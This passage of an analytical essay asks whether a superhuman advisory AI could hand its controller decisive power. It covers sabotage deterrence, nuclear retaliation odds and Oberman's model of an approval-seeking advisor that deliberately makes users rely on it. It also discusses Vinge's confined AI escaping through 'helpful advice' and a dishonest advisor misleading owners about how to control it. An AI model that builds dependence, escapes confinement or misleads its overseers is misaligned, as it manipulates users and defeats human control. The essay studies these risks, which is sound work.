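Rivals who can't match an AI project may try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can already deter each other from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could start with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. It would have a reason to act whether it expected the leader to dominate everyone or to lose control of the AI.

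Sabotage would be a much better defence against an AI that is still in training than against an advisor that has already given its advice, because bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a weapon design that engineers already have. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when they know least about what the AI will be able to do. An advisor is also harder to recognise as a threat than an army of robots, because a data centre working on cancer drugs looks the same from outside as one working on weapons.

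The people who carry out the AI's advice may leak it. Rivals who learn that the AI has designed a weapon might still have months or years to sabotage the factory that makes it.

In 2019 Kokotajlo doubted that rivals could easily form a coalition to catch up with the leader, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. A coalition could wreck the leader's data centre without sharing any research, but it would have to accept the risk of war, since a nuclear power might retaliate for an attack on its most valuable project. The threat of such an attack is also less clear than the threat behind nuclear deterrence, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but states may disagree for months about whether a rival's AI project has gone too far.

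### Whether advice could defeat a secure nuclear force

Kokotajlo's historical argument is weaker when applied to nuclear weapons. His examples are warships and aircraft that newer models made nearly useless, but a 30-year-old nuclear missile can still destroy a city. A 30-year lead in most technologies may not give a decisive advantage over a state whose nuclear force could survive a surprise attack and retaliate.

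Some people think advanced AI would be enough to dominate rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Arnold similarly warned that if China developed human-level AI first, it could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". For either view to be right, the AI's owner would need some way to avoid or survive nuclear retaliation.

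Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider how AI might help a nuclear attacker avoid retaliation in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs. AI might help the attacker find and destroy the other side's missiles and submarines, disable the systems that transmit launch orders, or shoot down whatever the other side launches. They doubt that it would do any of these reliably enough for a leader to risk an attack.

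If a rival has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher. A single surviving submarine might launch 16 missiles with several warheads apiece. If the defence had a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 100 incoming warheads, about five would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be less than 1 percent.

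An advisory AI would have particular difficulty with two of the three methods. People would have to build large numbers of sensors to track every submarine, or large numbers of interceptors to stop hundreds of warheads, and either would take several years. Rivals would see much of this work and could respond with more missiles, decoys and quieter submarines long before the new system was ready.

Disabling launch systems is the most promising method for an advisor, because it could depend mainly on knowledge. The arithmetic above assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, but one flaw in shared software or codes might disable many at once. The December 2026 findings make this somewhat more plausible, because they concern mathematics that the whole internet had relied on. But they are not evidence that anyone can break into a nuclear command system, and the NSA's instructions to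 isolate vulnerable systems show how a nuclear power can respond once it learns of a weakness.

Cutting a nuclear-armed country's communications may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. An attack on the communications of a country with such preparations might convince its submarine crews or surviving officers that war had begun.

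The controller also couldn't rehearse the attack on the rival's real forces, so it would have to trust the advisor's claim that the plan would work. Since failure could bring nuclear retaliation, the controller would need to be almost certain. No experiment so far justifies that much confidence in an AI's untested advice about a hidden enemy.

A controller might instead leave a rival's nuclear force alone and outgrow the rival economically. A state that came to produce most of the world's goods could set the terms of trade, attract allies and decide most disputes, and a poorer rival could hardly threaten nuclear war over each of these losses. But the rival could still refuse to be conquered or disarmed, so the controller wouldn't have the complete domination that Bostrom's definition requires.

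The sceptics' case covers only the methods people have thought of. Physicists in 1930 could not have listed the atomic bomb as a threat, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. A superhuman advisor might find some equally unexpected way to disarm a rival, and no calculation about submarines can rule that out. People would still have to build what the advisor proposed and trust it without a full test, while the rival's missiles remained ready to launch.

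## Whether the power belongs to the controller or to the advisor

Premise 6 requires that the controller, not the advisor, directs the power that the advice produces. Several of the earlier premises are easier to satisfy if the controller stops judging the advice and follows all of it, but then it is no longer clear whether the controller or the advisor is in charge.

Following advice doesn't in itself give power away. A patient who does everything a surgeon recommends still decided to have the operation and could have found another surgeon. Similarly, a ruler who asks an AI how to capture a port and follows its plan exactly is using the AI for a goal the ruler chose. The ruler would give up much more power by also letting the AI decide whether to capture the port and what to do next.

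### A model of growing reliance

Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how someone could gradually give up control without noticing. In his example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the person follows the directions turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. The person still chooses the destination but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

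The model tracks reliance, written ε, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the advisor's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the advisor has no influence, and at ε = 1 it is in effect an agent that acts through the person. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

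Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round through disuse, and η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance. η might be near zero for a dry answer and higher for a flattering one. The factor 1 − ε is included because a message can increase reliance only where behaviour doesn't already follow the advice.

Suppose η is 0.10 for every message and δ is 0.05. Starting from zero, reliance is 0.10 after one round. In the second round, 5 percent of that fades and the message adds a tenth of the remaining 0.90, which makes 0.185. Reliance reaches 0.37 after five rounds and 0.54 after ten. It settles at 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, where each message adds as much reliance as fades. If the advisor stopped building reliance after ten rounds, reliance would halve in 13 or 14 rounds. These rates are only illustrative, and Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature.

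He defines the human's power as the best result they can guarantee whatever the advisor says, and the advisor's power as how far it can move events, for better or worse, from the course they would have taken without it. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Without the advisor, they always choose the hard task. If the advisor always directs them to the easy one, they do the hard task in only a fraction 1 − ε of the rounds. After ten rounds at the rates above, they can guarantee only 0.46 per round.

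An advisor that always recommended the hard task would leave this person no worse off. By Oberman's definition, they would still have lost just as much power, because they couldn't resist if the advisor changed course. This matters in practice for a would-be ruler, because a ruler whose reliance on the advisor is very high dominates the world only as long as the advisor keeps helping.

### An advisor that wants approval

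The advisor's objective in the model is its user's approval, not power. This is a realistic assumption because AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that cultivates reliance but lowers its approval by c. People who already rely on the advisor rate its answers higher, by α times ε, so cultivating reliance lowers approval now but can raise it in later rounds.

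Whether the investment pays depends on how much the advisor values later rounds. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, a first cultivating message pays for itself when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

The table shows the advisor's best strategy if the relationship never ends, with c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and no fading. With these values, a cultivating message carries a one-time penalty of 0.1 and raises approval by up to 0.01 in every later round, and the threshold for γ is about 0.91.

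| Weight of each round relative to the last (γ) | Cultivating messages | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

The advisor sends all its cultivating messages at the start and then stops, because each one has less behaviour left to influence than the one before. If reliance fades, the advisor may never stop. In a case Oberman computed with the earlier rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the best strategy is to cultivate forever, and reliance settles at two-thirds.

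In a relationship that ends after a fixed number of rounds, a cultivating message has less time to bring in later approval. At γ = 0.95, sending one in the first of fifteen rounds brings later approval worth 0.097, just less than the advisor gives up by sending it. With sixteen rounds it brings 0.102, so the advisor sends one. The same AI with the same rewards therefore behaves differently depending on how long people keep talking to it. The immediate harm is tiny, though, because the advisor's best strategy in a sixteen-round session is to send a single cultivating message, which raises reliance to 1 percent.

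### Which limits on influence help

A controller can't rule out reliance on the advisor by checking for it before first use, because the conversation that follows changes how much people rely on it. Measuring how far each message pushes the person doesn't work either, because an advisor can build reliance by recommending what the person was going to do anyway.

A cap on reliance limits what the person can lose if someone outside the conversation enforces it, but the protection can be weak. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5 percent, Oberman's upper limit on the loss is half of everything the person could have achieved. A cap also can't undo permanent changes. If an advisor recommends a disastrous war in every round and the ruler has a 5 percent chance of following the advice each time, the chance of war within 50 rounds is 92 percent.

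Short relationships remove the reason to cultivate a user's reliance, at least for an advisor whose only goal is approval. In the model, a reset returns reliance to a low level every few rounds. Oberman describes the reset as wiping the AI's memory, but that wouldn't erase a person's habit of obeying it, and he grants that a user who still trusts the AI after the reset remains exposed. Every few weeks, a controller could replace the staff who read the answers, but could hardly replace the ruler.

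Both limits also make the advisor less useful. A ruler who ignores most of its advice, or who keeps bringing in staff who don't know how to work with it, stays in control but gains a smaller advantage.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is people who use advice to form their own plans. A driver who hears "turn left" may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but people in the model either obey or do what they would have done without the message. Oberman shows that someone who learns from the messages can guarantee at least as much as someone who doesn't, so the model may overstate the loss. This makes no difference at full reliance, because a fully reliant person never acts on their own plans.

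Good generals and engineers often use advice in this way. A strong chess player who finds a sacrifice and asks only whether it works is still choosing their own moves. A controller whose staff use advice this way could learn a great deal from an advisor without relying on it in Oberman's sense.

Reliance on the advisor in the model also doesn't depend on how well the advice works. It grows with each message meant to cultivate it and fades at a fixed rate, even if the last recommendation lost a war. Real rulers tend to dismiss advisors after a defeat, so the model probably exaggerates the danger here too.

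Oberman's analysis may be too optimistic in other ways. An advisor could change what people want, a possibility Oberman leaves for future work. People also lose skills they don't use, and neither a cap nor a reset restores them. After ten years of letting an AI plan every campaign, a general staff might still be free to overrule it but unable to plan a campaign without it.

Finally, a single number for reliance doesn't show which decisions the person relies on the advisor for. A ruler might follow all of the AI's advice on metallurgy and none of it on which generals to trust. That ruler would be in a much stronger position than one who did the reverse, even if both followed half of the advice they received.

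### Whether people defer more over time

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether reliance grows with use, and most of it comes from people discussing their personal lives. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They reported taking slightly more of its advice with each session, by about 0.08 standard deviations. They also rated it more competent and useful each time, so they may have had good reason to rely on it more. After the five days, they were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than friends, acquaintances or experts. The study had no comparison group without an AI.

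*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. People usually prefer advice from friends and family to advice from an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of a flattering AI than among users of a neutral one. The difference came from feeling understood, not from feeling more certain. This supports Oberman's assumption that some messages build reliance more than others. But the shift appeared early and then persisted, which is different from reliance that keeps growing for months.

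Even one conversation in which people share their feelings with an AI can make them more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). However, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks reported feeling more attached to it, but their self-reported dependency did not measurably rise.

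*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who use AI more often in daily life rely more on its advice, although they don't ask for advice more often. This is only a correlation, so frequent use may lead people to trust AI, or people who already trust it may use it more.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and they didn't follow the same users over time, so the rise doesn't show that anyone became more deferential. They also note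 that deferring to someone isn't always disempowering.

They found that users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average, which weakens the case for keeping relationships short. In Oberman's model, an advisor doesn't cultivate reliance in short sessions because doing so lowers its approval at the start. Without that initial loss, cultivating reliance is worthwhile even in a session of two rounds. A thumbs up is a crude measure, and the conversations that users chose to rate may not be typical, but the loss the model assumes may well not occur.

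None of this shows how a government would behave after years with a superhuman advisor. Staff who test the AI's designs would learn when it was wrong, while most people who ask an AI about their relationships don't. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, such feedback made people much warier of a bad chatbot. But an advisor that was nearly always right would be much harder to stop following.

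### Whether superintelligence would absorb its owner's power

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent systems would take power from their owners instead of giving them more. On this view, the race to build one is self-defeating, because the winner wouldn't control it for long, if at all.

Aguirre says that meaningful control requires being able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He expects people to lose these abilities, partly because keeping control would mean competing with something faster and better at strategy. He argues that even a perfectly loyal system would think too fast and too deeply for people to direct it meaningfully, and that competition would push developers to delegate more to their systems and restrain them less.

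Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a human chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. For the staff, the chief executive's night of sleep lasts nearly 17 days. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of Anthropic describes how the well-meaning staff find ways to work around their boss because the company can't wait. Elsewhere Aguirre imagines an AI devoted to a potted fern, which has left it some notes and can answer one question a week. However loyal the AI is, it has to make most of the decisions itself.

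These arguments are mainly about agents, and Aguirre says autonomy does the most to turn AI from a tool into something that absorbs power. An advisory AI can't work around a slow ruler by itself. If it finishes a plan in a second and the ruler takes a month to read it, it can't carry out the plan in the meantime. The ruler can also override the advice by doing nothing, limit its effects by refusing to act on certain subjects, and switch off the AI's computer, which controls nothing outside itself. Understanding the advice and changing the AI's goals are the only tasks that remain as hard as Aguirre says.

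If thousands of the ruler's officers can consult the AI directly, they may begin to act on its answers without waiting for orders, which would put the ruler in much the same position as the slow chief executive. Reserving the AI for a few people at the top would prevent this but waste much of the advice.

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) warns that a confined AI could use its advice to escape. Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine its results. Vinge asked readers in reply to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, he wrote, you "could come up with 'helpful advice' that would incidentally set you free".

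Speed helps the prisoner less than this suggests. Five years for the prisoner would be about two and a half minutes for the masters, who would have time to read less than a page. The prisoner could perfect that page, but the masters would still have to believe it and carry it out at their own pace. The warning is more convincing when the advice is helpful and the escape is a side effect. For example, the AI might design an excellent data centre whose network its owners don't fully understand.

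Vinge also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is demanding, because a dishonest advisor would have a strong motive to mislead people about how to control it.

Others think the people who own such systems are the greater danger. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), argues that the fundamental problem is the raw power superintelligence would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, rather than whether a machine escapes. Vinge also worried about this, writing in a later version of his essay that using computers to amplify the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

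### Honest advisors, several advisors and human ones

The controller's position is much safer if the advisor has no aims of its own, as with a Scientist AI that worked as intended. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that researchers usually picture a superintelligence as a mind pursuing goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. An AI needn't fit this model. An advisor without aims wouldn't exploit people's reliance on it, however great. But an engineer or a spy could, by secretly altering its answers, gain all the influence that the advisor's honest answers had earned it.

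Consulting several advisors would help expose such tampering. Suppose each of three advisors gives the wrong answer to 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, but if they are copies of one model with the same faults, it will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Independent advisors would probably have to come from different laboratories. A company with exclusive access to the best AI has only one such advisor, while a government that controlled several laboratories might have more.

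Rulers have often depended on better-informed advisers without losing power to them. Elizabeth I of England relied on William Cecil for nearly 40 years. Wilhelm I of Prussia, later German emperor, relied on Otto von Bismarck for 26 years and reportedly complained that it was hard to be emperor under such a chancellor. Yet Wilhelm's grandson, Wilhelm II, was able to force Bismarck out in 1890. Bismarck's greater knowledge didn't protect him, because soldiers and officials still obeyed the emperor.

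Advisers who did take over usually had land or troops as well as knowledge. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left government to officials called mayors of the palace, and in 751 a mayor named Pepin deposed the last king and took the throne. Pepin's family already had great estates and commanded the army. Japan's emperors kept their throne for centuries while shoguns governed in their name, and the shoguns were also military commanders. An AI that only advises has no land or troops, so it would have to persuade the people who have them.

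But the comparison also suggests that dismissing an advisor can weaken the controller's position. Within months of Bismarck's departure, the new government let his secret treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. The young emperor had kept his authority but lost much of the skill behind Germany's position. He could at least appoint another human chancellor. A controller who dismissed a superhuman advisor would have no comparable replacement, and might lose the advantage if the plan needed new guidance every week.

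But weapons and factories already built on the AI's advice would still work. A controller who mainly asks for things that people can build, test and keep therefore has a better claim to the resulting power than one who asks the AI what to do every day.
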